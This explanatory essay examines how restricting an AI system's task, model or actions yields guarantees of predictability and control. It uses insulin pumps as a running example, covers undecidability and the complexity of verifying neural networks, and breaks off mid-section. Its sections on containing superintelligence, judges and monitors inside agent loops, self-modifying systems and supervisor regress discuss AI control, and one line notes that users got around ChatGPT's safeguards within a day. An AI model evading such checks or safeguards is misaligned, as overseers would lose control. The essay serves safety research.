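# Constrained AI architectures and the guarantees of predictability and control they can give

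## What it means to constrain an AI system, and what counts as a guarantee

A constrained AI system is one whose builders restrict its task, model design or permitted actions by construction, rather than relying only on training or instructions. The aim is to make the system predictable and controllable enough that someone can vouch for it before it runs. This aim comes from older branches of engineering. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power argue for safety from precise requirements and from components that give the same output for the same input. Large neural networks fit this approach badly, because developers train them on a general objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what they can do. Proposals for recovering the older kind of assurance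 include "guaranteed safe AI", set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), and Bounded AI, which would cap a system's capabilities and confine its effects to a chosen domain.

A hospital infusion pump, for example, pushes a drug into a patient at a programmed rate. Suppose the drug is insulin, which lowers blood glucose, and software sets the dose. The software could be a language-model agent that reads the glucose sensor and the nurses' notes and can send the pump any command. It could also be a small model that takes three numbers and picks one of twelve doses that the hospital's pharmacists have approved.

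*DiabAgent* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested the free-acting version in simulation, connecting language models to a simulated insulin pump and running them on 212 three-day tasks with virtual patients. With Claude Opus 5.5, the agent averaged 73.5 on a 100-point score of glucose control, against 71.2 for OpenAPS, an open-source rule-based controller. The four other models scored below OpenAPS. In one task, the infusion site leaked and only 15 percent of the insulin reached the tissue. The agent replaced the infusion set nearly thirteen hours after the leak began. The leak came back twice, but the agent kept adding insulin and did not replace the set again. The virtual patient spent 10.65 percent of the three days in the target range, compared with 44.56 percent under OpenAPS. A good average can hide failures like this one, which is why an average alone is not enough.

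### Where a restriction can sit

A task restriction limits which problems people use the system for, or which environments they use it in. The hospital might allow the dosing software only for adult inpatients, on one insulin concentration, with a working glucose sensor. These stated conditions are the system's operating domain. They restrict the software's use only if the hospital enforces them, for instance with a lockout that hands control to the nurse when the sensor stops working, because an instruction in the manual doesn't prevent the software from running outside them.

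A model restriction is a limit on the learned model itself, whether on its size, its layers, or the functions it can represent. The small dosing model has one because it can only output a number from 1 to 12. Each number refers to an entry in the pharmacists' list, so no input can make the model choose a dose that isn't on the list.

An action restriction sits outside the model and determines which outputs take effect. Hospitals already restrict human staff this way with smart pumps, which carry a drug library, a table of dose limits for each drug and care area. The trade magazine TechNation distinguishes a soft limit, which prompts the clinician to confirm, from a hard limit, which blocks delivery. Only the hard limit is an action restriction, since a soft limit is just a warning. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, suggests that hospitals consider hard limits for high-risk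 drugs. A shield is a component that blocks or replaces an action that could lead to a forbidden state. Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, put one between a language model and a simulated pump. Its fixed code trims any dose that would push the insulin still active in the body above a cap set for that patient, and cancels extra doses when glucose is low and falling fast.

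One could instead keep the language-model agent and add a gate that rejects every command not on the list of twelve doses. The patient would then receive the same range of doses as from the small model, but a fault in the gate would let through whatever the agent requested. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ICU Medical Plum* (2025) describes a fault of this kind in 1,701 pumps, where one programming workflow could bypass the alert for the maximum dose.

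An instruction is not a restriction in any of these senses. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of diabetes counselling, used a prompt that told a language model to avoid prescriptive treatment advice. The prompt made such advice less likely, perhaps much less, but the model could still produce it. The researchers also gave the model only de-identified glucose summaries and invented cases. This is closer to a task restriction, because the model could not reveal patient identities that were missing from its input.

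A training result is not a guarantee either, even when the training objective includes a safety limit. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained diabetes controllers with eight methods that reward good glucose control and penalise breaches of a limit. Each controller learned on one simulated patient and then treated nine others. For seven of the eight methods, the share of time in the target range fell by between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points. (The eighth method's share was below 40 percent for every patient, so it had little room to fall.) The limits shaped what the controllers learned, but nothing enforced those limits when the patient changed.

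### Predictability and controllability

Predictability means people can say in advance what a system will do, or how often it will fail. Controllability means people can limit what it does, stop it or correct it. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes control as the ability to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour at any time.

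A system can be predictable without being controllable, and the reverse. An infusion pump that always delivers two units an hour behind a dead screen is predictable, but the nurse cannot use its controls to change the rate. Something close to this has happened. In July 2025 the manufacturer ICU Medical warned hospitals that two sequences of programming steps and alarms could leave the interface of its Plum Duo pump unresponsive. According to FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* notice for that pump, the remedy at the bedside was to exchange the pump and program the new one. The company had no reports of injuries. Conversely, if a language-model agent chooses the doses, nobody can tell which dose comes next, but a hard cap blocks any dose above the limit and a working stop button lets the nurse stop the pump.

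A predictable system may also be useless. Zhou and colleagues describe a classifier that routes customer complaints to one of five departments and always picks a wrong one, so anyone can predict with certainty that its next answer will be wrong.

In practice, control depends on prediction. A stop button helps only if the nurse knows when to press it, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a person who oversees a system without being able to anticipate its failures provides a false sense of security. Insulin makes the problem worse because it keeps working for hours after delivery, so stopping the pump does not undo the last dose. For a drug like this, limiting each dose gives the patient protection that a stop button cannot.

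### Specifications and verifiers

Any guarantee about the pump requires a specification, which is a statement of what the pump must and must not do, written precisely enough for a machine to check. It might require that no dose exceeds four units, that no dose starts while the sensor reads below 80 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood), and that delivery ends within a second of someone pressing the stop button. Engineers call a requirement that must hold at every moment an invariant. In *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (software as a medical device), a paper written partly by staff of a verification company, Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain that engineers then translate the requirements into logic, and a tool either proves that the device's software meets them or returns a counterexample, the exact sequence of inputs that violates one of them. *Verifying User Interfaces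 using SPARK Ada* (2025) addresses a pump already in wide use, the T34 syringe pump, and traces design errors in such devices to their small screens and limited input controls.

Dalrymple and colleagues find that people can frequently write adequate specifications in some areas, including medical-device software. This is harder for open-ended tasks, such as their example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether a piece of advice harms someone depends on countless facts about that person and the world, and people disagree about what harm is. Much of the value of restricting a system's task comes from narrowing it until someone can state what correct behaviour would be.

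A verifier is a procedure that decides whether a system, or a single output, meets the specification. It is sound if it never approves a violation, and complete if it approves everything that complies. A dose checker that rejects every dose is sound but prevents treatment, while one that approves every dose is complete but offers no protection. Because unsoundness makes a device less safe and incompleteness makes it less useful, a designer who must sacrifice one property in a safety-critical device would naturally sacrifice completeness.

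For the small dosing model, there may be no need to sacrifice either. Suppose its inputs are a whole-number glucose reading from 40 to 400 or a code for a missing reading, one of five trends, and one of fifty levels of active insulin. That makes 362 × 5 × 50 = 90,500 possible inputs, so a computer can run the model on all of them and check every answer against the rules for a single dose. But the agent reads free text, and no computer can enumerate every note a nurse might write. Its verifier has to analyze inputs in bulk, and sound methods for doing this tend to reject some acceptable designs. For programs of unrestricted form, the general question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in all cases.

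### What tests, statistics and proofs establish

Evidence that the pump meets its specification comes in three strengths: passed tests, a statistical guarantee and a formal guarantee.

If the software completes 1,000 simulated patient-days without breaking a rule, that result, treated as a passed test, establishes only what happened on those days. The testers may not have tried a case in which the software would break a rule. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

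A statistical guarantee is a bound on how often a failure occurs under conditions like those sampled. To get one from the same 1,000 days, the tester must assume that the days are independent draws from the conditions the pump will meet in service. If the true daily failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.003. So the tester can say, with 95 percent confidence, that the pump fails on at most about 3 days in 1,000. A hospital that runs 200 of these pumps could still average about four failures a week within that bound.

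Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a car drives a million miles without a safety driver having to intervene, one may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. (At 95 percent confidence, the arithmetic above supports only a bound of about three in a million.) They add that the inference holds for the same operating domain, and that the domain can shift by itself, for instance if human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars. The same problem applies to the pump, because a failure rate measured on adults does not bound the rate on the neonatal ward. The drop that Kwon and colleagues measured came from a change of patient alone.

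A formal guarantee is a proof that the specification holds in every case covered by a stated mathematical model. If the specification concerns effects in the world, the proof requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment. What the model must include depends on the claim being proved. Proving that an insulin pump never delivers a dose above four units requires a model of the software and the pump mechanism. Proving that the patient's glucose never falls below 70 requires a model of the patient's body, including the effects of meals, illness and exercise, which is far harder to get right.

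The easier proof leaves many failures uncovered. In Sarkar's simulations, even with the shield in place, the better of the two language models had a catastrophic failure rate of 1.60 percent in adults and 1.48 percent in adolescents, where failure meant glucose below 40 or above 600 mg/dL. The gap is clearer in the case of the leaking pump in Li and colleagues' study. The device interface checked each command against dose limits and minimum intervals, delivered 59 of the 60 doses that the agent requested and refused one for coming too soon. A proof that the interface enforces its rules would have held for all three days without lowering the patient's glucose.

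Some proofs about outcomes guarantee only a probability. Kwon and colleagues prove one for a shield that forecasts glucose before it permits an action. To keep glucose above 70, they set the shield's threshold at 70 plus a margin ε. If the forecast overestimates glucose by more than ε with probability at most α, then after any permitted action glucose stays at or above 70 over the forecast period with probability at least 1 − α. The mathematics is sound, but the guarantee depends on α, which someone has to measure on patients similar to future patients. The shield they ran is also less strict than the one in the theorem, because it makes flagged actions less likely without ruling them out.

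A world model can fail because it leaves something out. In 2026 Fresenius Kabi told hospitals that dropping an Ivenix pump might loosen its touchscreen cable, which might make the screen register random touches. FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* notice for the Ivenix lists two serious injuries. A proof about the pump's code that assumes every touch comes from a clinician would still be valid after the drop, but it would not cover random touches. People can also bypass the system. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 63*, from the body that accredits US hospitals, cites a 2016 study in which bypassing the smart pump or its drug library made up about 10 percent of infusion errors and policy violations.

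Small gaps in the world model add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps supports confidence of at least (1 − ε)^*n* in the real world. A pump that makes a decision every five minutes takes 864 steps in three days, so an ε of one in ten thousand gives a lower bound of about 92 percent. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them explicitly so others can challenge them. Malhotra and colleagues would go further and have monitors check the unproven assumptions while the device runs.

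All of this evidence applies to only one version of the software. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026) covers 13,613 pumps that may start delivery without showing a soft-limit alert, and attributes the problem to a software design change. After an update, tests need to be rerun, failure rates measured again, and any proof affected by the change redone.

The order from tests to proofs ranks kinds of evidence by how much each establishes when its assumptions hold, not by how much each matters to the patient. A hospital might reasonably prefer a well-measured bound on dangerous lows to a flawless proof about dose size.

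It might also prefer the agent. In a separate experiment on a leaking infusion site, Li and colleagues had the agent decide once an hour. It scored 55 when it saw only device data and its own records, and 98 when it also received meal details and written reports of events. Each condition was run only once, but the gap is large, and the small dosing model can't take written reports as input. A hybrid could read the reports and still choose among the twelve doses. It would keep the limit on dose size but lose the exhaustive check of 90,500 inputs. Anyone designing the pump, or any other constrained AI system, has to work out which restrictions give which guarantees and how much useful work the system can still do under them.

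## What computability theory rules out, and what restriction restores

The proof that no algorithm can check every program against a specification starts from the halting problem. The problem is to decide, from the text of a program and an input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a week might stop the next day or never. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program and every input.

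The usual proof assumes that such an algorithm, H, exists. One could then write a second program, D, that reads a program's text and uses H to determine whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H outputs about it, so H is wrong about at least one program.

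### From stopping to behaviour

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result about stopping to other program behaviour. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial behavioural property for all programs. A property is behavioural (textbooks say "semantic") if it depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Never requesting more than four units of insulin is a behavioural property, whereas having fewer than a thousand lines is a property of the program's text, which a computer can check by counting.

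The proof turns any checker for the insulin rule into a solution to the halting problem. For any program M and input w, we can write a dosing program that first runs M on w, discards the result, and then requests five units. If M never stops on w, the dosing program never requests anything, so it obeys the rule. If M does stop, the dosing program breaks the rule. A checker that judged every dosing program correctly would reveal whether M stops on w, for any M and w, and no algorithm can do that. For other properties, the proof replaces the five-unit request with a program that differs, on the property in question, from a program that never answers.

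*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person. The machine runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world. The paper defines two functions for containing it. Harm(R, D) decides whether running R on D would harm people, and Control(R, D) blocks the run if it would and allows it otherwise. The paper then constructs a program that runs an arbitrary program T on an input I and then harms people. This program does harm exactly when T stops on I, so a working Harm function would solve the halting problem. Neither Harm nor Control can therefore exist for all programs. To extend this result to a superintelligent machine, the paper explicitly assumes that such a machine could run any program.

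Their definition of containment requires Control to allow every harmless run as well as block every harmful one. The theorem therefore rules out only a Control that is sound and complete and always reaches a verdict. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, in practice, a small rate of error is the best that can be achieved. As with the dose checker, a designer can ensure that Control errs only by blocking harmless runs.

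### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

These proofs concern a checker that must work on every possible program, including programs written to defeat it. They leave open whether someone can prove a given program correct. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that the halting theorem does not make every program's halting unpredictable, and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) makes a similar caveat about Rice's theorem. Meyer and Ritchie had already warned in the 1960s, in *The complexity of loop programs*, that a problem can be undecidable in general even though algorithms can handle the cases people mostly care about.

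*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) uses sorting to show what a proof can do. Nobody can test a sorting program on all of the infinitely many possible lists, but a programmer can prove that it puts every list in order. Rice's theorem does not rule out this proof, because the programmer wrote the program so that it could be proved correct.

Some recent writing about AI overlooks this distinction. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) recommends teaching students that, by Rice's theorem, guarantees of aligned behaviour in AI systems can never be total. That is true of a service that promises to certify any AI system a customer brings in, but it doesn't follow for a company that certifies one system of its own design. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* concludes from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models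 will behave unpredictably. A system able to run any program will have some behaviour that no general method can predict, but this leaves open which behaviour that is and whether the specification depends on it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is pessimistic about general guarantees but accepts that these worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

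The busy beaver problem shows that particular cases can be proved even when no general method exists. A busy beaver is a very simple computer that writes the most symbols on a blank tape of all those that have the same number of internal states and eventually stop. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers of every size. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues reported about 40 machines with five states that people believed would never stop, though no one had proved it. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all of them in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. Larger machines will need new arguments, and no fixed set of arguments will be enough for all sizes.

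Restricting a model's form can make it easy to check whether it meets its specification. Agarwal describes a classifier that reads a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold θ. Its specification is to output 1 on at least 95 percent of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who never tries an input there cannot tell them apart. Agarwal concludes that no verifier limited to finitely many queries can be both sound and complete. That holds if the verifier can only feed inputs to the classifier and observe its outputs. But θ is the classifier's only parameter, so someone with access to the model can verify it by comparing θ with 0.05.

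Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that restriction helps, and mention that engineers use formal verification for restricted classes of programs in safety-critical work such as train scheduling. They reject restriction for superintelligence because the problems people would want such a machine to solve, such as epidemics and climate change, seem to require unrestricted programs and the whole state of the world as input. This is a judgement about usefulness, which computability theory doesn't settle.

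### Building from operations that always finish

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same distinction and argues that if the trouble lies in checking arbitrary systems, builders should assemble systems from parts whose properties they already know. The argument, which first appeared in the preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), has four steps.

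Restricting a neural network to a finite number of operations guarantees that it always produces an output. A standard network consists of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions, each of which finishes in a fixed time, and a network with a finite number of layers performs a finite number of them. A recurrent network, which feeds its results back into itself, also always produces an output if the builder fixes the number of rounds.

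The next restriction fixes the input length at L bits, which leaves 2^L possible inputs. Melo and colleagues assume a judge function, a program that takes an input and the model's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Someone can run the model on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each result. If every result passes, the specification is formally guaranteed to hold. The small insulin model is an example, since 17 bits are enough to number its 90,500 possible inputs.

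With L = 20 there are 1,048,576 inputs, and a computer that checks a thousand a second finishes in under eighteen minutes. With L = 1,000 there are about 10^301, which would take more than 10^284 years at a billion checks a second. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of plain text, shorter than many nurses' notes. So a question can be decidable but infeasible to answer by enumeration. The amount of time that better methods save depends on the form of the network.

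The proof by contradiction no longer works against such a network. It needed a program D that contained the checker and did the opposite of what the checker predicted, but a network with a fixed number of operations can't run a check that consists of running that same network a million times. Melo and colleagues say that establishing a property of one finite computer by such means requires a much larger computer. Agarwal argues that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to current language models, because they have a fixed context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and limited numerical precision, and that the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

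In the third step, the system runs the judge on each output as it arises, instead of enumerating and checking all the outputs in advance. If the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes a fallback that the judge is known to accept. Every output that takes effect therefore satisfies the judge, whatever the model computed and however long its input. The system must run the judge once per output, and the fallback may be less useful than the answer it replaces. This is an action restriction, and shields for robots and other controllers work the same way.

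The guarantee assumes that the judge always finishes, that an acceptable fallback exists for every input, and that no output bypasses the judge. It also covers only what the judge tests. For an insulin pump, a fallback of delivering nothing passes any rule about maximum doses, but a patient left on that fallback for a day may become seriously ill. Melo and colleagues say that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

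Undecidability can also arise from the model's outputs. If the model writes software and the judge must decide whether that software would ever cause harm, the judge has to handle arbitrary programs, and Rice's theorem applies in full. A judge that always finishes and never approves a harmful program must therefore reject some harmless ones.

### What an agent loop does to the guarantee

The fourth step concerns loops. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally stops when it produces a special end marker. It may never produce one, so developers cap the number of tokens. An agent adds a second loop, in which the software calls the model, carries out the action it requests, feeds back the result and calls the model again until the model signals that the task is complete. The cap makes each call finish, but the whole process might not. If it doesn't,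 a judge that examines only the finished result never runs. Melo and colleagues conclude that the loop makes the system's alignment undecidable again.

Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. This restores decidability if the agent also takes in a limited amount of information at each step, but the resulting check is enormous. An agent that runs for at most 50 steps and reads at most 1,000 bits at each one could receive 2^50,000 different sequences of input. Melo and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest keeping the number of cases near 2^80, rather than the 2^1,000,000 states that a million bits of memory can take. Checking 2^80 cases at a billion a second would still take one machine about 38 million years, or a million machines 38 years.

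They also propose a utility function equal to the reward for the state the agent reaches minus a penalty that grows with time. Eventually the penalty exceeds any possible reward. If the largest reward is 100 and the penalty after *t* minutes is e^(0.1*t*), this happens after about 46 minutes. The penalty gives the agent a reason to stop but doesn't force it to. An agent that maximises its utility imperfectly, or that learned a slightly different utility in training, could carry on, whereas the counter works regardless of what the agent has learned.

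For many rules, the judge works better inside the loop. If the software submits each action to the judge before carrying it out, no forbidden action takes effect, however long the agent runs and even if it never finishes. This requires only that each call to the model or the judge ends. The guarantee covers rules about individual actions, and rules about sequences of actions to the extent that the judge can see the earlier ones. It doesn't ensure that the agent will complete its task.

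### Why stopping is not enough

Melo and colleagues go further and state that making halting decidable for an autonomous system also makes its other non-trivial properties decidable. Without a limit on the inputs, this is false. Take any program M, with its input fixed, and define

f(n) = 1 if M stops within n steps, and f(n) = 0 otherwise.

A program for f runs M for n steps and reports whether M has stopped, so the program always finishes. But f is 0 for every n exactly when M never stops. An algorithm that could decide whether any given program of this kind always outputs 0 would therefore solve the halting problem. The same problem arises for an insulin pump if its software requests five units on day n when M has stopped within n steps, and two units otherwise. The software answers promptly every day, but no general method can determine whether software of this kind will ever break the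 four-unit rule.

Primitive recursive functions are those a program can compute if it fixes the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop starts. All such programs stop, but Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, proves that it is still undecidable whether one of them outputs 0 on every input, or whether two of them give the same output on every input.

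Some questions that are undecidable for arbitrary programs become decidable when every program is guaranteed to halt. One is whether a program outputs 0 on input 7. An arbitrary program may never answer, but a program that always halts can simply be run. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) characterizes the properties that are decidable for classes of always-halting programs. One consequence is that any property an algorithm can decide from a program's text can also be decided by running the program on finitely many inputs, given a bound on the program's size. Reading the code of an always-halting program therefore gives a general method surprisingly little beyond what running it would reveal. Rules about a fixed list of inputs are decidable, but most rules about all inputs are not.

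Bounding the inputs closes this gap. If the day number n can't exceed 1,000, we can check every case in a thousand runs. The bound is part of the operating domain, so the device has to enforce it.

Matos asks more generally which restrictions on inputs and outputs make such questions decidable. A filter on the inputs helps only if it lets through finitely many values. The function f shows why: if M stops, any infinite set of inputs includes one large enough to reveal it. A filter on the outputs works if it makes the answer the same for every program. Masking by a judge does this for the question "does the system ever produce a forbidden output?" The judge replaces every forbidden output, so the answer is no, whatever the model inside computes.

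A program that never halts can still be checked if its memory is fixed and finite. An insulin pump, for example, should run until someone turns it off, and permanently stopping it after a million steps would create a new danger. Suppose its controller carries ten bits of memory from one decision to the next and receives one of 90,500 possible inputs each time. With 1,024 possible memory states, that makes about 93 million combinations of state and input. A computer testing a thousand per second could go through them all in 26 hours. If none leads to a forbidden dose, the controller will never give one, however long it runs. An agent that can write files and search the web isn't limited to such a small memory, which is a large part of why it is hard to check.

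### All finite systems, and systems that rewrite themselves

In June 2026 a critic replied to Melo and colleagues that even when systems are finite, no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds across all of them. The critic accepts that exhaustive search can, in principle, decide whether one specific finite system is safe. The objection rests on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950: no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether the statement is true in all finite structures. A structure here is a collection of objects with relations among them.

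The argument is similar to the trick with f. For any program M, we can write a statement that is true only of structures containing a record of M's run from its first step to its last. A finite structure can contain such a record exactly when M stops. So a method for deciding whether the statement is false in every finite structure would also decide whether M runs forever. Although each structure is finite, nobody can say in advance how large a structure to examine.

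A manufacturer rarely needs a guarantee that broad. A hospital wants to know about a particular pump, which has one processor, a known amount of memory and one version of its software. The broader question does arise when a product has no fixed size, for instance when a ward may connect any number of pumps to one server. Even then, Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a general method that works for every statement. If each pump enforces its own dose limit without consulting the others, a short proof is enough to establish that the limit holds on every pump, however many are connected.

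The second part of the critic's reply, about systems that modify themselves, matters more in practice. The critic describes self-modification as a rule that turns the current program into the next one. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and some further technical conditions hold, no algorithm can decide for every program whether applying the rule once leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, because "keeps its status when the rule is applied" is a non-trivial behavioural property. The critic therefore concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified to stay safe, and equates these systems with narrow AI.

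The theorem is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, as the critic's own example shows. The property in that example is "gives an answer on every input", and the rule deletes every answer except the one for input 0. No algorithm can tell which programs keep their status, because that requires knowing which ones originally had the property. But someone who already knows that the current version has the property also knows that the next version will lack it. The conclusion does hold for looser rules. If the next version is whatever program the current version writes, certifying the current version's doses gives no information about its successor's, and predicting those is undecidable in general by Rice's theorem.

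Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on how freely the system may change. The critic concedes that it may not apply if the system can choose only from a small, fixed set of permitted changes, though this restriction reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. Another option is to certify every new version separately. The critic objects that a new version may act before its certificate is ready. This can happen if the system switches over immediately, but an ordinary release process keeps the old version running, or stops the device, until the check is complete.

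The critic also considers having one general AI supervise another, and argues that any supervisor able to audit a general, self-modifying system would have to be general too, and so would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This is a serious objection to supervisors that must understand everything the supervised system might do. It is weaker against a simple judge that examines each action, because the judge doesn't have to predict the system's future behaviour or change when the system does. If the pump's software may rewrite its dosing model every night but cannot alter the gate that admits only the twelve approved doses, a proof about the gate stays valid through every rewrite.

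## How the cost of checking grows as a network is given more freedom

Running a model on every possible input becomes impractical well before the input reaches a hundred bits. To guarantee anything about a larger model, we need a method that handles many inputs at once. Complexity theory, which sorts decidable problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the length of the question, sets limits on how fast any such method can be in the worst case.

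An algorithm can solve a problem in the class P in polynomial time, meaning time that grows as a fixed power of the length of the question. For a problem in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer. NEXP is the corresponding class for problems where checking a solution may take exponential time, so that each extra symbol in the question can double the work. EXPSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory, which can take even longer than exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. NEXP-complete and EXPSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. NP-complete problems have none either if P and NP differ, which is the standard assumption.

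Verifying a network usually means checking reachability, which is whether any input in one region can lead to an output in another. For an insulin pump, the first region might be all glucose readings below 80 mg/dL and the second all doses above zero. If any such reading can lead to such a dose, the network can break its specification.

### Reachability in a small network

In a ReLU network, each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example with two inputs and three such units that outputs the larger input exactly. A second network with the same layout but different weights outputs 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, so it also seems to compute roughly the larger input. The verification question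 is whether it is ever wrong by more than 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 100.

Each unit is either on (passing its sum through) or off (outputting zero). Once we fix which units are on, the network is a single linear formula, and its largest error over a region is easy to find. Three units allow at most eight on-off patterns, and only three of these occur when both inputs are between 0 and 100. In one of them, the second unit is off and the error grows with the first input. The network outputs 107.9 for the inputs 100 and 0, an error that the three test results did not reveal.

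The same method works for any ReLU network, but every added unit can double the number of patterns, so forty units allow about a trillion. As is typical of problems in NP, running the network once is enough to prove that an input is bad, but finding such an input may mean searching a huge number of cases.

Keeping the network narrow does little to avoid the search. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that reachability is solvable in polynomial time at width 1 but NP-complete at width 3. Width 2 is an open question. For networks with at most four units in each layer, the problem is NP-complete even when both regions are simple boxes. For the common smooth alternatives to ReLU, it remains NP-complete at width 6 even with a margin of error that lets the verifier give either answer in borderline cases.

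### Why limiting steps helps more than limiting width

A controller runs repeatedly, and each decision affects the state it must respond to next. If we combine a dosing network with a model of the patient's body, we get a network that receives its own output as its next input. We then have to check whether the system can reach a forbidden state after any number of steps.

Bournez and colleagues find that reachability for a width-4 network used this way is NP-complete if the question gives the step limit in unary, NEXP-complete if it gives the limit in binary, and undecidable if there is no limit. A limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 strokes to write in unary but only ten digits in binary. The steps are the same either way, but complexity theory measures difficulty relative to the length of the question, and each extra binary digit doubles the number of steps the verifier has to consider.

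The proof builds a width-4 network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a finite set of internal states and a tape of symbols with no length limit. At each step it reads the symbol under its head, writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right, and may change state.

A single exact number can store an entire tape. Bournez and colleagues write the number in base 4, using the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The tape 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. To read the first symbol of a tape x, the network computes

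lead(x) = 1 + 8·ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8·ReLU(x − 3/4),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For 55/64 this gives 3, the code for the symbol 1. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 3 then removes that symbol and leaves 7/16, or 0.13 in base 4, which is the tape 01. To put a symbol at the front, the network divides by 4 and adds the new digit divided by 4.

A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it cannot read the first digit of an ordinary binary number, which requires a jump at 1/2. With the base-4 digits 1 and 3, every tape that starts with 0 is encoded as a number between 1/4 and 1/2, and every tape that starts with 1 as a number between 3/4 and 1, so the output can change gradually across the gap.

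The first of the four numbers stores the tape to the left of the head. The second starts with a few digits for the machine's state and continues with the tape from the head onward, so moving the head means taking a digit off one of these numbers and adding it to the other. The third is scratch space for the calculation.

The fourth number is an alarm for invalid inputs. A reachability question covers every point in a region, and almost none of those points encodes a tape. For example, 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, which contains forbidden digits. Without a check, the network might turn such an input into a forbidden output for reasons unrelated to the machine. So before each step the network checks the next digits, and an invalid one raises the alarm above zero. For 1/8, it rises to 1/2. Once raised, the alarm never falls, and the target region contains only points where the alarm is zero.

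The network therefore reaches its target exactly when the machine reaches its accepting state, so without a step limit, determining whether it does is again the halting problem. Bournez and colleagues also apply the construction to a universal machine, which can run any program written on its tape. This gives a single fixed network for which no algorithm can determine for every starting point whether the network reaches its target, even with full knowledge of the weights.

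A limit on width caps how many numbers the network carries, but each number can have any number of digits. Each step uses only a few new digits, so a limit on steps also limits how much of the input can affect the result. This makes the question decidable, though answering it may still take a lot of computation. If each of the pump's 864 decisions in three days uses forty units, there are 34,560 units and up to about 10^10,400 on-off patterns.

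The undecidability result assumes exact arithmetic. Each shift of the tape multiplies any error by 4, so an error of one part in a billion grows as large as the number after about fifteen shifts. On a real chip with finite memory the question is decidable, but even four 32-bit numbers have about 3 × 10^38 possible combinations of values. Bournez and colleagues suggest restricting the model to networks that never increase the distance between two points, because such networks cannot magnify hidden digits. They believe this would take reachability within a step limit out of the NEXP range, but they have not proved it.

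### Transformers that read text

Language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position collect information from other positions, and a small ReLU-type network then processes the result. The simplest kind to analyze is an encoder that reads a whole text and accepts or rejects it.

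In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study whether there is any text that an encoder accepts. Many safety questions take this form. Suppose an encoder screens medication orders and must never approve one that has a drug name without a dose. The encoder can break this rule exactly when there is a text that has a drug name without a dose and that the encoder accepts.

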